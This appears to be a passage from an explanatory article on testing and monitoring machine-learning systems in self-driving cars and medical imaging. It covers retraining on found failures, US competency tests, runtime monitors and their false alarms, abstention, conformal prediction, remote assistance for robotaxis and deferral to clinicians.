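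The gap probably affects the successful runs as well. If each estimate independently had a 91.2 per cent chance of including the truth, only about one in 10,000 sequences of 100 estimates would include it every time. Real errors cluster, so this figure is only rough, but many of the 33 recovered runs must have tested well without being proven safe.

The proof also assumes that an action that is safe in one situation is safe in every less risky one. This is reasonable for braking, since braking hard enough for a car 45 metres ahead is also enough for one 65 metres ahead. It is doubtful for steering, because a car close to the left edge of its lane should steer right, but steering right would push a car near the right edge out of the lane, even if that car were slightly farther from its edge.

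Nine of the 12 failures occurred with one of the three controllers and none with another, although the perception networks were the same. The danger of a perception error can therefore depend on the controller, which is a good reason to test the whole vehicle. Like the icing rules, the contract covers only the listed environments, and foggy runs in a simulator can't establish conformance in a real dust storm.

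### Adding found failures to the training data

A developer who finds a failure can add it to the training data. This could make long lists of states unnecessary, but only if a model that learns from one failure also improves on related ones.

Experiments on whether training with some kinds of image distortion helps networks handle others have had mixed results. In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues found that networks trained on a particular kind of distortion beat people on that kind but did very badly on others. Training on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns scattered pixels black or white, didn't make them robust to uniform noise, although both look like grain to a person. In 2020, Evgenia Rusak and colleagues found that training with carefully tuned random noise improved networks' results on many kinds of distortion absent from their training.

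Such training can also do harm. Dong Yin and colleagues reported in 2019 that networks trained with added noise handled noise and blur better but fog and reduced contrast worse. The training had made the networks rely less on fine detail and more on broad patterns of light and dark, which fog changes. A developer who fixed a car's night-time failure this way could make the car perform worse in fog.

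The AdaVision study provides the most favourable evidence. After Gao and colleagues retrained models on groups of failures that users had found, the models did better on new images from the same groups. Accuracy didn't fall on ordinary images, and it rose on some unfamiliar data sets. These results may differ from those of the noise experiments because the users had collected coherent groups of varied photographs, while the noise experiments repeated one mathematical operation. However, the study tested models on single images, not on choosing a car's actions.

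The experiments suggest that retraining often fixes errors on the group of inputs the developer has identified, sometimes helps with other inputs and sometimes causes errors on them. None of these studies used current driving systems, and companies seldom publish results from before and after retraining. Mobileye says the purpose of its tools is targeted training but gives no such comparison.

An average score can hide the errors that retraining introduces. Suppose retraining lowers the number of failures in 100,000 test scenes from 3,000 to 2,000. It may have fixed 1,500 failures and caused 500 new ones in scenes the old model handled correctly. Sijie Yan and colleagues studied these "negative flips" in 2021 and found that they occur even when the new model is more accurate overall. The update is still a clear improvement if the 500 scenes are scattered at random, but if they include most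 of the scenes with wheelchair users at dusk, the car has become dangerous to people it used to detect.

The developer therefore has to rerun the tests for every state after each update, not only for the state it set out to repair. With 1,000 states and 300 runs for each, as in the earlier examples, each release requires 300,000 runs, which is feasible in a simulator but not on a test track.

The developer also has to keep some of the failures it finds out of training, to use as a test. If a search finds 400 scenes with people in yellow raincoats, the developer could train on 300 and keep 100 that show different people and streets. The test becomes less reliable as the developer reuses it to choose between versions of the model. Suppose it retrains the model 20 times, and every version would pass 90 per cent of such scenes in the long run. The best of the 20 will typically pass about 95 of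 the 100 by luck, and the developer will be tempted to release it because of that score.

### Competency tests in the United States

Regulators who publish their tests face the same difficulty, since developers can train on those tests too. In July 2026 NHTSA's head, Jonathan Morrison, described a plan to define "behavioural competencies" for automated vehicles, with a test for each. Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that Morrison wants the standards to be objective enough for a manufacturer to "know with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. That certainty matters in the United States because manufacturers certify their own vehicles instead of getting government approval for each model before sale.

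The plan is at an early stage. The federal regulatory agenda, on an Office of Management and Budget website, scheduled a first request for public comment for October 2026 and calls for tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable". The Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026), a 19 November round-up, covers a proposal on vehicle lighting but doesn't mention a competency notice. Officials hope to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The supporting research may take longer, since NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation* announces a three-year, $5 million consortium to gather data for the standards.

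Crash tests show how a published list can lead developers to fix only the listed cases. In 2012 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body that rates cars, introduced a test in which the front corner on the driver's side strikes a barrier. Manufacturers strengthened their cars to pass it. In 2016 the institute ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs with good driver's-side ratings, and only one earned a good rating. The published test had made drivers safer, but many of the improvements did not extend to the passenger's side.

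Companies still appear to wait for the details of a test. The Federal Register (2025) describes a letter in which a manufacturers' association asked NHTSA to delay changes to its safety ratings by at least a year, partly because the agency hadn't published its procedures for testing pedestrian protection. Companies can reasonably want to know how they will be measured, but a learned system makes it much easier to prepare only for the test. A developer could reproduce the published scene in a simulator, with the same dummy, clothes and crossing angle, and train the system on it thousands of times.

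People also practise for their driving tests, and society accepts the result. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an industry group, acknowledges in a release carried by AI Online that these tests don't show a person's skill in every situation. Examiners can rely on what people have in common, because someone who stops for a pedestrian in a blue coat will also stop for one in yellow. The evidence on rare combinations shows that it is unsafe to make this inference about a learned model.

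Existing tests can also be unsuitable for the opposite reason. When testers put Waymo's system through several of the hardest test procedures for driver-assistance systems, they couldn't evaluate most of them as designed because the car avoided the conflict before it began. A test that forces every car into an emergency would measure emergency braking but not the better skill of avoiding emergencies.

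NHTSA could make training for the test less rewarding by publishing the requirement and the range of conditions, then drawing the actual scenes at random on the day. Developers could prepare only by making the car perform well across the whole range. But this would give up the certainty that Morrison promised. A car that fails in 1 per cent of the permitted scenes would pass 50 random ones about 61 per cent of the time, so the same car could pass one test and fail the next. A fixed list would remove that uncertainty, but the certificate would then cover little more than the scenes on the list.

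Other American rules rely on the developer's argument instead. California adopted regulations in April 2026 that require manufacturers to submit detailed safety cases, and the state can refuse or revoke a permit (Wilson, Mizerak and colleagues, *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment*). In Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act would have manufacturers certify their own systems against a safety-case standard and would allow up to 90,000 vehicles instead of 2,500, according to Reason's *The Self-Driving Car Fight in Congress Isn't Really About Safety at All* (2026). Another bill, the Stay in Your Lane Act, would make manufacturers define an operational design domain and would forbid driving outside it.

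A safety case can address situations that no published test includes, but the manufacturer writes it and decides what to emphasise. Tests that the manufacturer didn't choose would be a useful check on it. *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026), an opinion piece in Streetsblog USA, proposes that NHTSA combine the two. Manufacturers would identify the situations in which ordinary driving rules conflict with emergency directions or temporary road layouts, then demonstrate what the car does in each and what happens when its confidence drops. Regulators would also check which actions a remote assistant may authorise. The wrong answer about the school bus in Austin is a good reason for this check.

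According to the agenda entry from the Office of Management and Budget, NHTSA also intends to define measures that predict and track safety outcomes for each competency. If cars passed the construction-zone test but kept driving into closed lanes, as Waymo's did after a recall, the agency would know from these measures that the test needs changing.

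## Detecting difficult inputs in operation and handing over

Testing before release will miss some difficult inputs. Developers can therefore add a runtime monitor, a component that checks during operation whether the model's current output should be trusted. The monitor computes a score for each input and compares it with a threshold. If the score is on the wrong side of the threshold, the system does something safer, such as slowing a car or passing an X-ray to a radiologist. Developers often set the threshold so that 95 per cent of normal inputs pass.

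Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, placed three monitors around a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Before the network runs, one monitor checks that the aircraft's position and angle fit a normal approach, and another checks that the image's brightness, colour and detail are within the range of the training images. After the network runs, the third checks whether the network's internal values resemble those from images it got right. The simple rules about position are the easiest of these checks to verify. Only about 64 per cent of the training images in the public collection they used met the declared approach limits, so an image can resemble the training data and still lie outside the operational design domain.

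### How the main monitors work

The score that takes the least computation is the model's own confidence. If the threshold is 80 per cent and the model gives its best answer 55 per cent confidence, the monitor rejects the answer. This check detects many ambiguous inputs, because a well-trained model divides its confidence between the plausible answers. The check misses inputs that the model gets confidently wrong, such as a collapsed lung without a chest drain.

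An ensemble monitor runs several networks trained on the same task from different random starting points, and measures how much their outputs differ. Suppose four networks give an average probability of 50 per cent that a lesion is malignant. If all four output 50 per cent, the image is probably ambiguous. If two output 99 per cent and two output 1 per cent, the networks have learned different rules, and the training data didn't determine which rule is right. Disagreement can expose a rare combination of features, but not if all four networks learned the same shortcut.

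A feature-distance monitor uses the list of numbers, z, that the network computes just before its answer. Developers calculate the average list μ for each class in the training data, and a matrix Σ that describes how the numbers normally vary. The squared distance of a new input from a class is

d² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

and the monitor raises an alarm if even the nearest class is too far away. Dividing by the normal variation means that a deviation of 20 counts as 2 units if the number usually varies by 10, but as 20 units if it usually varies by 1. The method can detect blur or a new scanner. It did worst in the comparison of 16 methods on ambiguous images, which can closely resemble the training data.

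Reconstruction monitors measure how accurately an autoencoder rebuilds each image. An autoencoder trained on clear street scenes rebuilds them well but makes large errors on an image taken through water drops on the lens, so a large error triggers an alarm. Ferreira and colleagues point out in their survey that the autoencoder may generalise differently from the model it monitors. It may accurately rebuild an image of a worker holding a stop sign, because each part resembles its training images, while the driving model misinterprets the scene.

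Consistency checks flag outputs that can't all be true. A pedestrian who appears, vanishes and reappears in successive video frames suggests a detection error, and so does a laser echo from a place where the camera shows empty road. These checks require no examples of failure, but they miss errors that persist from frame to frame and affect every sensor. They also work better for positions and shapes than for diagnoses, because few simple sensors can confirm what disease an image shows.

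The table gives a rough judgement of how often each method can detect each kind of difficult input.

| Monitor | Ambiguous | Degraded | Conflicting signals | Rare combination | Shift in appearance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | Often | Sometimes | Sometimes | Seldom | Sometimes |
| Ensemble disagreement | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes | Sometimes |
| Feature distance | Seldom | Often | Seldom | Sometimes | Often |
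| Reconstruction error | Seldom | Often | Seldom | Seldom | Often |
| Consistency across time or sensors | Sometimes | Often | Often | Seldom | Seldom |

The last column covers only shifts that change how inputs look. If a disease becomes rarer, each scan still looks typical, and the change shows up only in the share of positive results across many patients. If a medical body redefines the disease, the scans don't change, so a monitor that checks only scans can't detect the shift.

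### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate monitor raises mostly false alarms when difficult inputs are rare. Suppose one input in 1,000 is difficult, and the monitor flags 95 per cent of difficult inputs and 5 per cent of the others. Out of 100,000 inputs, it flags 95 of the 100 difficult ones and 4,995 of the 99,900 ordinary ones. Only 95 of its 5,090 alarms, about 2 per cent, are correct. For half of its alarms to be correct, the monitor could flag at most about one ordinary input in 1,050.

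If a monitor flags 5 per cent of normal images, a car that processes ten images a second would have a false alarm every two seconds on average. Developers can require an alarm to last for several frames, which removes brief false alarms but delays the response to real ones. Combining monitors can raise the false alarm rate. If four monitors each flag 1 per cent of normal images, independently of one another, together they flag about 4 per cent.

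The usefulness of such a monitor depends on how the system responds to an alarm. In the example, there are about 53 false alarms for every correct one. Easing off the accelerator 53 times to avoid one collision may be acceptable, but stopping 53 times on a motorway is not. A developer can use a sensitive threshold for mild responses and a stricter one for drastic ones.

Alarms that are individually unreliable can together reveal a shift in the inputs. If a hospital's monitor normally flags 50 of every 1,000 scans and then flags 80 of the next 1,000, the increase is about four times the usual random variation. The hospital can't tell which of the 80 scans are a problem, but it has good reason to check whether someone has changed the scanner settings.

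### Benchmark results

Real monitors often fall well short of the 95 per cent detection rate in that example. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 image classifiers with thresholds that accepted 95 per cent of familiar images. Monitors based on the models' confidence and similar scores also accepted, on average, more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar images. At a detection rate of 40 per cent, fewer than 1 per cent of the alarms in the example would be correct.

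The methods rank differently on medical images. *OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) tested 24 monitors on 14 data sets of tissue slides, surgical videos and brain scans. When the unfamiliar images resembled the familiar ones, the average AUC for telling them apart was 0.53 using the model's confidence alone, barely better than guessing. It was 0.72 using distance from the nearest training examples and 0.96 using the best method, which measures feature distance at several layers of the network.

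Gutbrod and colleagues found that the best method, despite its 0.96, mainly detected changes in image appearance, such as those from a different scanner. It was much worse at detecting a different type of tumour imaged with the same scanner at the same institution. It had also used some unfamiliar images to set its weights, which a hospital can do only for the kinds it already has.

A model can even be more confident on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. When the surgical network labelled an instrument a "grasper" in familiar videos, its average confidence was 79 per cent. In videos of robotic surgery on pigs, with instruments it had not been trained on, its average confidence in the same label was 94 per cent. A monitor that rejected low-confidence predictions would have accepted many of the wrong labels.

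More data and larger models help, but not reliably. In the tests by Li, Lu and colleagues, even the largest network, trained on images from across the internet, left an error of more than 5 per cent that no feature-based monitor could have removed. Extra data of the familiar kind made one method worse. That method, a relative of the ensemble, relies on uncertainty about which rule the network should have learned, and the extra data reduced this uncertainty on unfamiliar images as well as familiar ones.

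### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

Monitors for unusual inputs detect whether an input is unusual, but a safety engineer needs to know whether the model is wrong about it. A model may be right about a pedestrian in an unfamiliar coat and wrong about one in an ordinary coat. Suppose a model makes mistakes on half of the 100 difficult inputs in the earlier example and on 1 per cent of the 99,900 ordinary ones. It then makes 50 mistakes on difficult inputs and 999 on ordinary ones, so even a perfect detector of difficult inputs would prevent less than 5 per cent of the mistakes.

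Li, Lu and colleagues add that confidence and feature distance don't measure unfamiliarity. A classifier that has learned only to tell cats from dogs may confidently label an aeroplane "dog", because it never had to learn what sets animals apart from aircraft. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The feature-distance monitor's AUC was only 0.54, because the network represented dogs much as it represented cats.

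Training a network to cope with a change can also make that change harder to detect. The better developers train a network to represent scans from different machines alike, the harder it is for a monitor to detect a change of scanner from those representations. This is harmless if the diagnoses stay correct, but the monitor can't detect whether they do.

The benchmark that Ferreira and colleagues published in 2021 scored monitors separately on detecting unfamiliar inputs and on catching the model's errors. A monitor that flags a familiar image as unfamiliar is wrong about novelty, but it still prevents an error if the model has misclassified the image. They tested three monitors on 79 data sets with new classes, noise, sensor failures and other problems, and found them no more accurate than a random monitor. Later methods are better, but *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal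 Failure Detection* (2026) cites recent studies in which methods tuned to detect unfamiliar inputs generally did worse at detecting a model's mistakes.

Novelty detection still matters when none of a model's possible answers is right. A model with no animal classes, for example, can't label a horse correctly, however confident it is. Some unfamiliar inputs also lead to errors far more dangerous than the average mistake. A system therefore needs to detect both unfamiliar inputs and likely errors, and developers should judge it by how many dangerous outputs it stops and how many good ones it blocks.

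### Abstention

A model that abstains gives no answer when its monitor raises an alarm. The usual way to judge abstention is to plot the error rate among answered inputs against the share of inputs answered. Suppose a model would get 70 of 1,000 scans wrong if it answered them all, and it abstains on the scans where its confidence is lowest. Four points on its curve might look like this.

| Scans answered | Error rate among them | Wrong answers stopped | Right answers withheld |
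|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 7.0% | 0 | 0 |
| 950 | 5.3% | 20 | 30 |
| 800 | 2.5% | 50 | 150 |
| 500 | 1.0% | 65 | 435 |

If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the error rate would stay near 7 per cent however many scans the model declined. The lower the curve, the better the model separates right answers from wrong ones. The best point on the curve depends on who takes over the declined scans, since a hospital with one radiologist to spare may manage 50 extra scans but not 500.

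The curve can hide a failure in a rare state. Suppose four of the five errors among the 500 most confident answers are missed collapsed lungs in patients without a chest drain. Abstaining on half the scans cuts the overall error rate to a seventh of its original value but doesn't help these four patients. In 2021, Erik Jones and colleagues showed on several data sets that abstention can raise average accuracy while lowering it for some groups. Developers therefore need a separate curve for each state that matters.

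Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, tested using one score to detect unfamiliar images and another to detect likely errors. The model answered only if an image passed both. They mixed everyday photographs with unfamiliar images and counted an error whenever the model accepted an unfamiliar one. The best second score reduced the average height of the curve from 9.8 to 7.7 per cent when the unfamiliar images were very different from the training data, but only from 24.1 to 22.6 per cent when they resembled it.

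Those reductions are optimistic because Li, Sha and colleagues used the test images to choose the best pair of thresholds at each point. In another experiment, they set the thresholds with one kind of unfamiliar image and tested them on another. The combined score for precision and recall was 26.0, against 31.9 with the best thresholds for the new images. Developers don't know what the next unfamiliar input will look like, so the lower figure is closer to what they should expect.

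### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single answer with a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. For a 90 per cent guarantee, a developer might take 99 labelled scans not used in training and score each as 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the right diagnosis. The developer takes the 90th smallest score as the threshold q. For a new scan, the set includes every diagnosis whose score, 1 minus its probability, is at most q.

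If q is 0.8, the set includes every diagnosis to which the model gives at least 20 per cent. If the model gives a lesion 60 per cent for "benign" and 40 per cent for "malignant", the set includes both, which shows the doctor that the image is ambiguous. For a clear image, the set contains only one diagnosis. The system can hand over the case whenever the set contains more than one.

In general, for n calibration examples and a permitted error rate α, the threshold is the score at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, and the guarantee is

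P(right answer is in the set) ≥ 1 − α

The proof requires only that the new scan and the calibration scans are exchangeable, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely. With 99 calibration scans, the new scan's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the lowest 90. The guarantee holds even for a bad model, though a bad model's prediction sets will be large.

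The guarantee is an average over all inputs of the kind used for calibration. If a rare state makes up 1 per cent of those inputs, the sets could miss the right answer every time in that state and still meet the guarantee by containing the right answer for 90.9 per cent of the other inputs. After a change of scanner, the new scans are not exchangeable with the old ones, so the guarantee no longer holds.

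A developer can calibrate each known state separately, but with fewer than 99 calibration examples from a state, a 99 per cent guarantee requires the set to include every possible answer. Rina Foygel Barber, Emmanuel Candès and colleagues proved in 2021 that, without further assumptions, no method can guarantee useful sets for every individual input. The repairs therefore aim for a guarantee stronger than an average over all inputs but weaker than one for each input.

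Isaac Gibbs, John Cherian and Candès published one such repair in 2025. Their method guarantees coverage in many overlapping groups at once, such as older patients and patients scanned on a particular machine, and under a chosen family of shifts. Somebody still has to choose the groups or shifts, which is also the main weakness of verification. One older repair gives more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new inputs, but it works only if the relationship between inputs and answers hasn't changed. Another widens the sets after each error, so it needs the right answers soon afterwards, and a hospital may not have them for months.

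*World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) describes FAIL-Detect, a robotics method that learns signals correlated with failure and lets the conformal threshold vary over the course of a task. A later method adds the robot's recent history to anticipate failures. Neither method needs examples of failure, but calibrating on successful runs can limit only the rate of false alarms and can't guarantee what share of failures the monitor will catch. The same paper argues that developers can often collect failures during training and should use them.

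### Remote assistance

Detecting a difficult input helps only if someone or something can take over safely. Ferreira and colleagues found that most studies of monitors don't examine what happens after the alarm. Sometimes the system can recover by itself, for example by using a backup sensor or by reporting "vehicle" when it can't distinguish a car from a truck. Otherwise it usually brakes hard, which is dangerous on a motorway, or hands control to a driver, who may not have time to react safely.

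Robotaxis have no driver on board, so they contact a remote assistant. Koopman argues that the safety of this arrangement depends on four conditions. The car has to detect when it needs help, and the assistant has to understand the scene, have enough time and control to resolve the problem, and seldom make mistakes. If each condition held in 95 per cent of cases, independently of the others, all four would hold in about 81 per cent.

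The benchmark results show that the first condition is hard to meet. If a car doesn't detect that it is in difficulty, it sends no request and its remote staff can't help. An assistant who gets a request may also need to know what happened before it. A live view might show a person lying on the road but not whether the car hit them. It might also not show a "road closed" sign that the car passed a quarter of a mile earlier.

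An assistant can take tens of seconds to understand a complicated scene. At 30 miles per hour, a car travels about 270 metres in 20 seconds, so it has to reach a safe state by itself before the assistant can help. Stopping is often safe on a quiet street but less so on a railway crossing or in front of a fire engine. The assistant may also lack the authority to move the car.

Finally, the car usually can't correct a wrong answer. If it requests help because it can't determine whether a light is red, it has no way to check the reply. The assistant in Austin made this kind of mistake by wrongly telling a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals.

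Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors later closed, said in 2023 that its cars sent a request for help every four to five miles and that it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. Waymo told US senator Edward Markey in February 2026 that it had about 70 assistants on duty at any time for some 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, and that about half of the assistants worked in the Philippines. The ratios aren't directly comparable, because some of a fleet's cars are always parked or charging.

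Waymo stresses that its assistants advise the software and don't steer the car. Koopman disputes that such advice is optional, and he has the better argument when the car acts on an answer it can't check. Staffing ratios aren't enough for regulators, who would also need to know how often the cars failed to ask for help, how long they waited for an answer and how many answers were wrong.

### The San Francisco power cut

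On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo said its cars were designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 such junctions that day. But the cars sometimes asked an assistant to confirm it was safe to go. A surge of these requests delayed the answers, and some cars blocked traffic while they waited. Waymo suspended its service in the city until the next day.

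In an invented example, 70 assistants each take a minute per request, and 3,000 cars each ask for help once every two hours. That makes 25 requests a minute, so most of the assistants are free. If a power cut makes 800 of the cars ask every ten minutes instead, requests rise to about 98 a minute. The assistants can answer only 70, so the queue grows by about 28 cars a minute at first. An operator that staffs for the average day will have too few assistants whenever one event affects many cars.

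Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages, so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. This shortens the queue by removing some human checks. The change is reasonable if the cars handle these junctions well, and the 7,000 crossings are some evidence that they do. But the company didn't report how many of those crossings needed help, so the figure doesn't show how the cars would have managed alone.

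Stopped cars also affect people who never chose to use them. California's 2026 rules require operators to answer first responders' calls within 30 seconds. They also let emergency officials order a fleet to leave or avoid an area, and the operator must relay that order to its cars within two minutes. These limits are useful because anyone can check them, but they only measure how quickly the company responds, and a firefighter also needs the car to move. Both are hardest in a citywide emergency, when first responders' calls and the cars' own requests for help arrive together.

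### Deferral to clinicians

A diagnosis can usually wait for a person, so time is less of a problem than it is in driving. Deferring cases reduces errors only if clinicians do better than the model on those cases, so low confidence alone is not a good reason to defer. If a model is right on 70 per cent of a certain kind of scan and clinicians are right on 65 per cent, deferring those scans adds errors.

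Krishnamurthy Dvijotham and colleagues (2023) built this comparison into a system called CoDoC. It learns from past cases the confidence levels at which clinicians were right more often than the model, and defers to clinicians only at those levels. On British mammograms, it reduced false alarms by 25 per cent compared with the usual double reading, without missing more cancers, and cut the clinicians' workload by two-thirds.

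Christian Leibig and colleagues reported a similar result for breast screening in 2022. Their model alone was less accurate than the average radiologist. When the model decided only the cases in which it was confident, which were 63 per cent of the examinations, and left the rest to the radiologist, sensitivity was 2.6 percentage points higher and specificity 1.0 point higher than for the radiologist alone. These results imply that the radiologists did better than the model on the deferred cases and worse on the others.

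Clinicians aren't always much help with the hardest images. The dermatologists, for example, did poorly on skin lesions that five networks had misclassified. Handing over the same photograph of such a lesion achieves little, but a biopsy can settle the diagnosis. A deferral system should therefore be able to request more evidence as well as another opinion.

Both breast-screening studies also reused readings from radiologists' normal work, made without knowing which cases the model would defer. In practice, a radiologist who receives only the difficult cases may become more cautious or more tired. In a 2022 study by Elizabeth Bondi and colleagues, people labelled wildlife photographs most accurately when they knew that the model had deferred but couldn't see its guess. If doctors react in the same way, a hospital should tell them that a scan is difficult but hide the model's suggestion until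 they have read the scan.
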